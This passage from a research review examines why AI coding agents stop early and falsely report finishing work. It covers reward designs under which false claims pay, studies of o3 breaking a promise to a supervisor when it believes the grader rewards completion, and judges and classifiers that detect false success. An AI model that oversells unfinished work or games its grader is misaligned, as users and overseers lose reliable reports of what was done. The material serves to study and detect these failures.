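This remedy comes close to the first test in the table. The agent's conversations could not run longer than before, so neither forgetting nor context rot explains why a larger window would help. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from October 2025, supports this reading. It says the API told models with the beta window that they had 1 million tokens, so Devin's model was probably seeing a much larger number. But Cognition published no figures on how often either version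 stopped early and doesn't say what else it changed at the same time.

Cognition says the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise. This is hard to explain, because the API should have been giving the model the correct figure after every tool call. The model may have ignored the updates, or something in Devin's harness may have made them differ from the number of tokens actually left.

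Cognition also saw signs that requirements were getting lost. The model wrote more notes for itself near the end of its window, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. When Cognition let the agent rely on these notes instead of Devin's own memory system, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and an agent that continued from them could not have detected the omissions.

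### Greenblatt's observations of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a similar account of two later models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On large tasks with loose specifications, he found that Claude Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left part of the work undone and then claimed to have finished. It often did this right before it ran out of context. With Opus 4.6, which has a context window of 1 million tokens, the problem was less severe and tended to appear at "maybe around 500k to 700k tokens".

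Greenblatt suggests that Opus 4.5 may have had a drive to consider the task done before compaction could begin, perhaps because running past the context limit was risky in training. He thinks Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete mostly because its context window was larger, and that the underlying behaviour improved only moderately.

A single explanation doesn't fit both models' stopping points well. An agent that stops just short of its limit probably has some idea of where the limit is, but one that stops with 300,000 to 500,000 tokens left either badly underestimates how much room it has or is responding to something else, such as the length of its history or the amount of work already done. Greenblatt's setup kept Opus 4.6 from getting very close to the limit, so he couldn't tell whether it would have behaved worse there.

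Some of his observations count against forgetting as the explanation. When he asked the agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't, so the requirements were still available to it. The parts it skipped were also usually the harder ones, or ones where a mistake would be hard to detect, whereas forgetting would presumably have affected easy parts too.

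Opus 4.5 also cited nonexistent time constraints as an excuse, and Greenblatt found that agents with a stated budget used it as a reason to exit early. He therefore thinks setting the budget higher than one would otherwise want probably helps. This is consistent with agents responding to the limits they are told about, but an agent already inclined to stop could cite any available limit.

These are one person's impressions, and he says that he uses agents in an unusual way, on very difficult tasks with little supervision. He didn't run the same tasks with different context windows, and his work changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

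### Starting afresh or compacting

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour while building harnesses for long coding projects, and tried two ways to address it. With compaction, the same agent continues from a shortened history. With a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context window. The new agent reads a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

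Anthropic compared compaction with context resets in an engineering post that InfoQ (2026) covered that April. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so often that compaction alone wasn't enough for it to do well on long tasks, and resets became essential. Compaction frees up room, but according to the post it doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so the agent can still act as if it is about to run out of room. Resets, however, make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens, add delays, and work only if the handoff file contains everything the next agent needs.

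*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier harness work, describes new sessions in which a fresh agent saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. In the date-parser project, a new agent might find working code and passing tests and have no reason to suspect that the changelog entry is missing.

The handoff should therefore list what remains as well as what is done. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends progress notes, the project's version history, and a file that records whether each test is passing, failing or not started. If the file shows that 25 of 200 tests haven't been started, a new agent can see that the project isn't finished, provided the earlier agent's list was complete.

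Anthropic dropped resets when it moved to Opus 4.5. The post says the new model "largely removed that behavior" and the agents could work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and says the behaviour was gone, so the resets had become "dead weight".

This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's account of the same model. The conflict may arise partly because Anthropic's application-building harness gave Opus 4.5 one feature at a time and had a separate agent test the result. If the model had skipped something near the end of its window, the tester would probably have sent the work back, and the engineers might not have recognised the omission as an early finish. Greenblatt gave the model large research tasks that were hard to check. Neither side published how often the model finished early, so it isn't clear how much they disagree.

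With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into separate features. The agent that built a music-production program ran coherently for more than two hours, but it still left out parts of the specification. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button changed state without recording any sound. Anthropic doesn't link these omissions to the context window, and an agent could easily have left the same gaps in a short session.

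Anthropic's current documentation gives somewhat mixed advice on long sessions. *Context windows* calls compaction the primary strategy, while *Prompting best practices* suggests considering a fresh window instead, because the latest models are very good at working out a project's state from its files. *Prompting best practices* also still warns that Claude may try to wrap up as it approaches the context limit. Its suggested prompt tells the agent that the harness will compact its context automatically and that the agent shouldn't stop early to save tokens.

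### Experiments on estimates and budgets

No known experiment changes only an agent's stated budget and then measures whether it stops early, but several studies from 2026 examine parts of the question.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety in six models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for `n` disks takes `2^n − 1` moves. A panel of language models checked each model's reasoning for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while claiming that it lacked the resources.

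The share of failures in this class ranged from 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5, which caused Cognition so much trouble, had the second-lowest share, at 10.7%. A model's behaviour on a puzzle may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a long coding session. These models also announced that they were giving up, so their failures were premature stops but not false claims of completion.

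When a model expressed this worry, it overestimated its token use by about 24%, whereas models that didn't express it underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating leads models to give up. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished its answer, and they didn't vary the budget, so the data show only that overestimating and giving up are correlated. *BAGEN* (2026) improves on the timing by asking the agent partway through a run whether it can finish within a stated number of tokens and how many more it will need.

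Igbinedion and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Puzzle | Worry detected, before and after training | Solved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5% and 2% | 96.7% and 96.7% |
| 5 disks | 28% and 12% | 76.7% and 83.3% |
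| 7 disks | 63% and 34% | 3.3% and 6.7% |

Training roughly halved the worry, but the model's success rate on the hardest of these puzzles rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. With 30 puzzles of each size, that would be one extra solution. The model apparently couldn't solve most of the hardest puzzles with or without the worry.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of an agent's expectations. It kept the record of the task fixed and varied what the agent saw about whether it could continue and who was responsible for the remaining work. The agent's completion reports changed even though no more work had been done. However, the study didn't vary token budgets, and an agent may have used "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do.

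Other studies changed the actual size of the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran Qwen3.6 on the same 169 coding tasks with three window sizes, from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens, and scores were higher with larger windows. It tested the sizes one after another, so other changes over time may have contributed. A small window also limits the information available to the model, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped early.

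Devoto and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to current models. They gave four models budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, along with a tool for compacting their own history, a display of the budget used so far, and a warning near the limit. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the first warning and then gave its final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and kept working.

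Opus 5.5 used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, but this seems to have depended on the prompt. The models had instructions to consider compacting only after using 85% of the budget. When Devoto and colleagues removed this instruction, Opus compacted regularly, starting at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget.

It isn't clear how many of the answers Opus gave after a warning were premature, because Devoto and colleagues don't report whether it still had documents to read. At small budgets, Opus scored worse when it managed its own context than when the harness compacted it, possibly because it often answered too soon. But the harness also deleted the oldest events whenever a request exceeded the limit, so Opus may have lost evidence it needed. Repeating the 64,000-token runs with a display that showed a larger budget would help separate these explanations.

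## How training can reward the appearance of completion

OpenAI and several outside researchers suspect that training leads agents to call work finished when their own records show otherwise, a behavior that a full context window can't explain. They suspect training because the grader that scores an agent's work can't always distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished.

### One reward for a whole run

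AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. The grader may be a set of tests or another language model.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web agents with a simple version of this method. A run earns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. For a run with actions `a_1` to `a_T` and reward `R`, training increases

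`R × (log π(a_1) + ... + log π(a_T))`

where `π(a_t)` is the probability that the model gave to action `a_t` at that point in the run. The same `R` multiplies every term, so a careless action in a successful run gets as much credit as the action that solved the task.

Suppose an agent fixes a date parser, skips the documentation, and reports that it updated both. If the grader only runs the parser's tests, the run gets full reward, and training makes both the fix and the false report more likely.

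Smyth and colleagues point out that a single final reward favours false reports only if unfinished work with a convincing report can earn that reward. The information the grader has access to therefore matters more than how finely it divides the credit. A grader that reads the whole trajectory could detect that the agent never opened the documentation, even if it returns just one score.

### When a false claim pays

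Suppose finished work earns 1 and an honest report of partial work earns `h`. A false claim of completion earns 1 unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability `d`, and a caught claim earns nothing. The false claim then earns `1 − d` on average, which is more than honesty earns whenever

`1 − d > h`

If `h` is 0.4, the grader must catch more than 60% of false claims for honest reports to earn more reward than false ones. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of what any company uses. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more reward, so the agent doesn't have to do this calculation.

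A developer can also subtract a penalty `c` when the grader catches a false claim. Honesty then pays better if

`d > (1 − h) / (1 + c)`

| Reward for an honest partial report | Penalty for a caught false claim | Share of false claims the grader must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | All of them, and honesty then only ties |
| 0.4 | None | More than 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | More than 30% |
| 0.8 | None | More than 20% |

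Paying generously for honesty has its own cost. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability `p` and the effort costs `k`, for instance because the developer penalises long runs. An agent that always reports honestly gains by trying, instead of giving up at once, only if

`p > k / (1 − h)`

With `k` at 0.1, the agent should try any task with more than a 17% chance of success if `h` is 0.4, but only tasks with more than a 50% chance if `h` is 0.8.

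Accounting for effort also shows how one grader could lead an agent to do honest work on easy tasks and make false claims on hard ones. Suppose the grader catches 30% of false claims, an honest partial report earns 0.4 (`h`), and the effort of finishing subtracts 0.1 (`k`). Finishing then earns 0.9 and a false claim earns 0.7, so the agent does best by finishing when it can and falsely claiming to have finished when it can't. Smyth and colleagues make a similar argument without the numbers, noting that harder tasks take more effort to finish while claiming to have finished still takes little.

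Graders may miss many false claims. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without a corresponding gain in accuracy. An honest partial report might therefore score lower than a confident false one. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether this causes overclaiming.

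OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers a similar explanation. The company's earlier model o3 sometimes reported completing tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI says that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because doing so successfully earns a high reward. OpenAI can inspect its own training, so its explanation is informed, but it gives no experiment to support it. It also says that models may pick up deception from the text they first learn from.

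### Competing explanations

Fallible graders are only part of the debate. Researchers have proposed several explanations for false or premature completion, and these lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What the agent learned | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent-success-seeking | To look successful where checking is hard | It skips the parts that are hard to check, and admits this if asked |
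| Catering to a guessed grader | To satisfy the checks it expects | Its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader |
| Goal misgeneralization | To report completion, on tasks where it always did the work | False claims appear only when the work is harder than in training |
| Short training episodes | To finish within a few steps | It stops early with budget left, whatever it reports |
| An error it can't see | Nothing about reporting | It still thinks the work is done if asked |

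In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes a fairly general tendency of models to make their work look good, possibly at the expense of doing it well, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He attributes much of it to a jumble of habits that scored well in training and doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal. He thinks the main cause is how companies grade tasks that are hard to check, though he isn't sure how much of the problem better grading would remove.

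Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a code repository to asynchronous functions, which can pause while other work continues. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. The agent said it had kept the old functions for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, but it did only part of the work and didn't mention the rest.

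Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised the model both for editing existing tests, which can be a form of cheating, and for making tests fail. Leaving the old functions in place avoids both penalties. This is a guess, since he couldn't see the training, but a sensible penalty could plausibly encourage misleading work in this way.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even with a good grader. In one well-known example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward couldn't separate them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to claim completion in the same way. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did what it reported, the grader never had a false claim to catch.

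A better grader would help if false claims earned reward in training, but goal misgeneralization calls for harder training tasks. A company could tell which problem it has by searching its training runs for false claims that earned full reward.

### Agents that guess what the grader wants

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and stops as soon as they pass. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole, for instance by hardcoding the expected answers. Here the agent doesn't tamper with anything, but it works to the standard it expects the grader to apply, which is too low.

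Fu also cites an experiment from Google DeepMind's MONA project, in which an agent had to write a test before writing the code. The agent learned to write a correct but trivial test, such as one checking that an empty list produces an empty list, and then to write a function that always returns an empty list.

Fu says the problem tends to worsen as models become larger and more capable, but gives no measurements. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards, and measures it by changing those beliefs.

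Researchers took an early and a late version of o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

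| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents as after it learned that the grader rewards completion. It therefore seems to have acted by default as though completing the task was what counted. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that leadership wanted honesty. It considered an honest admission but reasoned, "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail", and it went on to make the promise and then break it.

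The documents covered a choice between secretly breaking a rule to succeed and admitting failure, which is very similar to the choice of whether to falsely claim completion, although breaking a promise is a different act. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports, the late version's behavior also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run and from versions of o3 that never had safety training. Most of the tasks were also short. When the researchers measured sensitivity to the grader through neutral choices of coding style, the increase was smaller and less consistent on more realistic programming exercises.

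Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit test files after outside researchers trained it on coding tasks with unit tests as the only check. On short Python tasks, its preference for one coding style shifted by an average of 86 percentage points when its beliefs about the grader changed, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, similar training increased the shift from 2 points to 15. This is fairly good evidence that training a model with a grader it can fool makes it cater more to graders in general.

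It is less clear how often agents think about graders during ordinary work. Fu cites an OpenAI study in which training raised, from 2% to 20.6%, the share of alignment tests where the model said it might be under evaluation. On capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding, the share stayed at zero. An agent can also act on a guess that it is being evaluated without stating that guess. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned a grader.

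### Training with a short step limit

An agent can also learn to stop early without having a concept of a grader. Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to use websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per task. Most of the tasks take about six steps, so a limit of five cuts off many runs that would have succeeded, and the model learns mainly from successful runs that end quickly.

The agent trained with a five-step limit improved fast, then got worse with further training. In testing, it often stopped prematurely even though it could take up to 30 steps. But the agent trained with a 20-step limit learned slowly, partly because it came to associate actions such as clicking random links with success.

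Shen and colleagues therefore raised the limit during training. In round `i`, the agent could take `10 × i` steps, with a maximum of 30. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on two sets of web tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
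| Limit rising from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With the rising limit, the agent's runs got shorter and then longer, and it returned to earlier pages more often. With the fixed limit of 10, its runs kept getting shorter.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that a training set-up can cause premature stops, but we can infer little from it about false claims, because the researchers measured success and not what the agents reported. The model is also old, and coding agents presumably train on much longer runs. Smyth and colleagues cite the experiment as a possible explanation for why current agents stop early, which seems a reasonable hypothesis.

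When asked for a GitHub repository from 2022, even the best of these agents found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. The larger training runs used a language model as the grader, and in a comparison its verdicts matched those of WebArena's own evaluator 88.9% of the time. Some wrong answers therefore probably earned the full reward.

### When the reward ignores the report

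*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to honesty when the grader can't be fooled and gives no credit for admitting failure. This matches the first row of the reward table, where an honest report and a false one receive the same reward.

The main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program checked the answer, so a false claim of success earned no reward. The researchers first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report its failures. They then trained it only on whether it solved the puzzle, and repeated this training 20 times.

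The model's solve rate on the puzzles stayed between 34% and 49%. It admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures, depending on the training run. The average admission rate hardly fell, from 67.7% before training to 62.8% after, because it rose in 10 runs and fell in the other 10. When it didn't admit a failure, the model either said nothing about it or presented a wrong answer as correct. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failures.

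Very small differences in training changed how often models admitted failure. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped the same calculations, which alters the rounding, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. They also ran eight tests that each restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that followed. In the most extreme test, the share ranged from 11% to 88%.

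The reward discouraged admissions of failure to some extent. Training compared several attempts at the same puzzle and favoured the better ones. Admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts, so training penalised them along with the rest of the attempt. In a small pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from this penalty raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. But larger follow-up experiments didn't show that shielding reliably makes runs more alike, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the variation between runs.

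Behaviour that the training leaves unspecified seems to drift, and reports of failure are one example. A comparison with a harmless phrase supports this simpler explanation. When the training examples contained "Thanks for the question" without any rule for its use, the phrase later appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

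These models are small and the puzzles involve no tools. When a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was prompted to report its failures, its honesty also varied a lot over eight runs, but its success rate varied more too. The results still count against assuming that reinforcement learning steadily makes every model less honest. They also mean that a developer can't use a model's task scores, or an earlier run of the same training, to infer how honestly it reports.

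### Whether the agent knows that it failed

Rewarding honesty can only help an agent that has some idea that its work is unfinished. Opus 4.5 typically admitted that work was missing as soon as Greenblatt asked about it, which is the strongest sign that agents often have some idea when they haven't finished.

However, the question itself may have prompted the answer. Greenblatt notes that asking an agent to look for issues can lead it to assume there is one, and one agent kept asking him which problem he was hinting at when there was none. Asking the same question after runs that were complete would show how often the agent wrongly says no. The agent may also have recognised the gap only when it looked back at its work to answer. Greenblatt isn't sure how available this knowledge was when the agent wrote its report.

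Shen and colleagues tried something similar with web agents. When their agent signalled that it was done, they told it to pause and think again. It changed its action about 25% of the time and otherwise confirmed its first decision. The agent caught some errors this way. In one case, it had found a page displaying the right address and then realised that the task was to change the address. One or more rounds of rethinking raised success on 62 tasks from about 24% to at least 28%, although too many rounds could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

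An agent that misread the task doesn't know that it failed. The agent that read the date with the month first would sincerely answer that it had fixed the parser. Many of the coding failures Park examined were of this kind, and rewarding candour wouldn't have prevented them.

Evidence of a failure isn't always enough to make a model report it. In Feng and colleagues' main task, telling the model that the verifier had found its answer incorrect didn't make admissions more consistent. Supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. The model may need a learned habit of reporting failure as well as evidence that it failed.

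### Rewarding an honest admission

When OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. Others involved disabled tools or referred to an image or other input that was missing.

| OpenAI's measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
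|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |
| Responses flagged in typical ChatGPT conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The first three improvements are large, but they come from tests that closely resemble the training tasks. On a benchmark designed by outside researchers, the model improved much less at recognising unanswerable questions. OpenAI also made many other changes between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding admissions. OpenAI doesn't report whether the new model gave up more often on tasks it could have completed, which is a risk, judging by the arithmetic.

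The fall in deception in ordinary conversations is more encouraging, because OpenAI didn't design those conversations to contain an obstacle. OpenAI used a monitor that read the model's private reasoning, and counted several kinds of deception, some of them minor.

The training seems to carry over less well to tasks that are possible but long and tedious. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet in Smyth and colleagues' tests they misled the user in nearly all the file reviews they left incomplete. An agent with a broken tool has an obvious obstacle to report, but an agent that leaves a file review incomplete would have to admit that it stopped reading. That admission might earn nothing if the grader rewards only complete work, so `h` could be high for impossible tasks and still be low for unfinished ones.

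Højmark and colleagues raise the more general concern that a model catering to graders may learn from this kind of training where graders reward honesty, and keep overselling its work elsewhere. That would fit the GPT-5.6 results, but so would an ordinary failure to generalise from one kind of task to another.

OpenAI has continued to run its deception tests. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added two behaviours that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and that its earlier tests had evidently not covered: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

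Feng and colleagues tried a different remedy: penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. This made the rate of admissions much more consistent between runs. It lowered task performance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but coincided with a small gain for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method preserves an existing habit, so it would help little if the starting model already overstated its work.

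A direct test of the reward arithmetic would train copies of the same agent with graders that differ only in how many false claims they catch, then count each copy's false claims on new tasks. None of these studies does this, so fallible grading remains a well-motivated explanation for false completion claims, with good but indirect support.

### Greenblatt's forecast and later models

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely eliminated. He was more confident that stopping early for no good reason would improve than that overselling would. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual questions on which human experts disagree.

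The forecast concerns tasks as hard for the new models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better results on a fixed benchmark wouldn't show whether it was right. By October 2026, half of the forecast year had passed and the evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra reported its coding work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but in *RUIBench* and *Multi-step SWE*, recent models still often reported success on tasks they had failed.

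Companies' descriptions of their models can't replace such measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as checking its work and says it "keeps going until it's done", but GPT-5.5 declared completion in most of its failed runs in *DevicesWorld*.

False claims were rarest in the Lean proofs, which agents could check before reporting. This fits Greenblatt's view that the problem is worst where checking is hard. It fits equally well with agents making false claims simply because they don't notice their errors, since they can learn from the checker that a proof is wrong.

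## Checking a completion claim with judges, reviewers and classifiers

Few tasks have anything like Lean's proof checker, so companies often ask a second language model to judge whether an agent finished its work. How well this works depends partly on the information the judge receives.

### What the checker can see

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed the date parser, updated the documentation, and run the tests, which all pass.

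| What the checker gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | A requested item that the report leaves out | A test run that never took place |
| Trajectory | An invented test run, or an error message that the agent ignored | A bug that no step of the run exposed |
| Delivered files | A stub, or documentation that still describes the old format | Whether the agent ran the tests it mentions |
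| Live access to the result | A wrong date, found by running the parser on a new input | A misreading of the request that the checker shares |

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the difference between the first two views. The experiment used a simulated customer-service desk, 100 correct runs produced by a script, and 300 faulty versions with one fault each. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as refunding the wrong amount, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

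A judge running on Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, first saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of those four faults they contained. That looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it saw exactly the same text. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

`share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged`

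which was zero here. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the final message. It flagged only 9 of another 50 runs in which an invented promise had been added to that message. A judge can evidently read the whole record without comparing the final message against it, which is the comparison needed to check a completion claim. The models were small and the faults were artificial, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

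Judges also often receive a shortened record. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) retested judges on cases they had judged correctly from the full trajectory, this time with part of it hidden. The judges lost 31% of their correct verdicts when one high-level action replaced several detailed steps, 31% when a subagent's work was hidden, and 20% when older history was removed. In some of the lost cases they reached the wrong verdict, and in others they reached none. Restoring the missing records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, so a judge should get the original log wherever possible.

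### Judges that read the conversation

Advani tested whether judges could identify false successes in customer-service runs from tau2-bench. Advani measured this with AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

Five judge models read about 300 runs under five prompts. One prompt included the full conversation, one left out the closing message, one left out everything the agent had said, one supplied a checklist, and one asked for a turn-by-turn review. Three of the judges also received the task's specification, including the expected actions.

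| Judge | Full conversation | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Full conversation and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |

No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, and several were close to guessing. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it, because Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it. But the prompt that scored 0.640 also left out the closing message, which the specification prompt included. When both prompts contained the full conversation, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632. With only about 100 runs of each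 kind, a difference that size could be chance.

Advani attributes the poor results to judges following confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with phrases such as "I cannot". Some of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure is usually right. A small experiment gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o took runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing messages as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

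Closing language is at most part of the explanation, though. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but even the best of them reached only 0.64. Judges may also struggle to work out from a conversation what the final database should contain.

Advani reports that judges did no better on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54. This result is much less informative, because all 200 runs had failed, half ending with the status `success` and half with `fail`. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered no every time would have scored 0.5.

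### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained two much simpler checkers. They count the words and pairs of words in a closing message, give more weight to those found in few messages, and learn which ones distinguish false successes from true ones. They scored 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, did no better, scoring 0.83.

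A company could use such a classifier to choose which runs a person should review. Advani compares the 0.83 classifier with the best judge at several review budgets.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by classifier | Classifier's flags that were right | False successes found by judge | Judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
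| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At 10%, a reviewer handling 1,000 runs would read 100, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20.

The judge's precision in this table is misleading, because the two checkers were tested on different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in each mixture follows from the published rates:

`share flagged × share of flags that were right / share found`

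False successes made up `0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72`, or about 7%, of the runs the classifier checked, which matches the full benchmark. For the judge, the share was `0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13`, or about 45%, so even random flags would often have been right. If only 7% of its runs had been false successes, the judge's error rates imply that it would have found about 15% of them while flagging the same share of runs, and that only about one flag in ten would have been right. The classifier therefore does have an advantage, and it is larger than the precision figures in the table suggest.

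The classifier would probably do worse on new tasks than its figures suggest. Finding 72% of false successes at this budget is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier scored when its training data included other runs of the same tasks. With an AUROC of 0.83, it would probably find closer to half of them.

Applying the classifiers to a new kind of work is harder still. When Advani trained them on airline support and tested them on retail, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier to 0.83 but made the other word-counting classifier worse. If 7% of runs are false successes, a company would have to verify about 1,400 runs to collect 100 of them.

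The comparison also favoured the classifiers because they learned from labelled examples, while the judges saw none. The labels came from phrases in closing messages, so a message containing "I cannot" could never count as a false success, and a classifier could learn this rule without learning anything about the outcome. Advani's best answer to this objection is a classifier that was trained on everything except the closing message and still scored 0.92. However, runs of the same task apparently could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks tend to fail.

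On AppWorld, a classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of app calls. But its task, too, was to separate failed runs marked `success` from failed runs marked `fail`, which anyone can do perfectly by reading the status field. The important result is the score of 0.83 on unseen customer-service tasks.

The five judges were also fairly old (the newest, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025), and none could query the database. Advani's results are good evidence against relying on an untrained judge that reads only the conversation, but they don't show how well a current model would judge with access to the database.

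### Judges that can inspect the result

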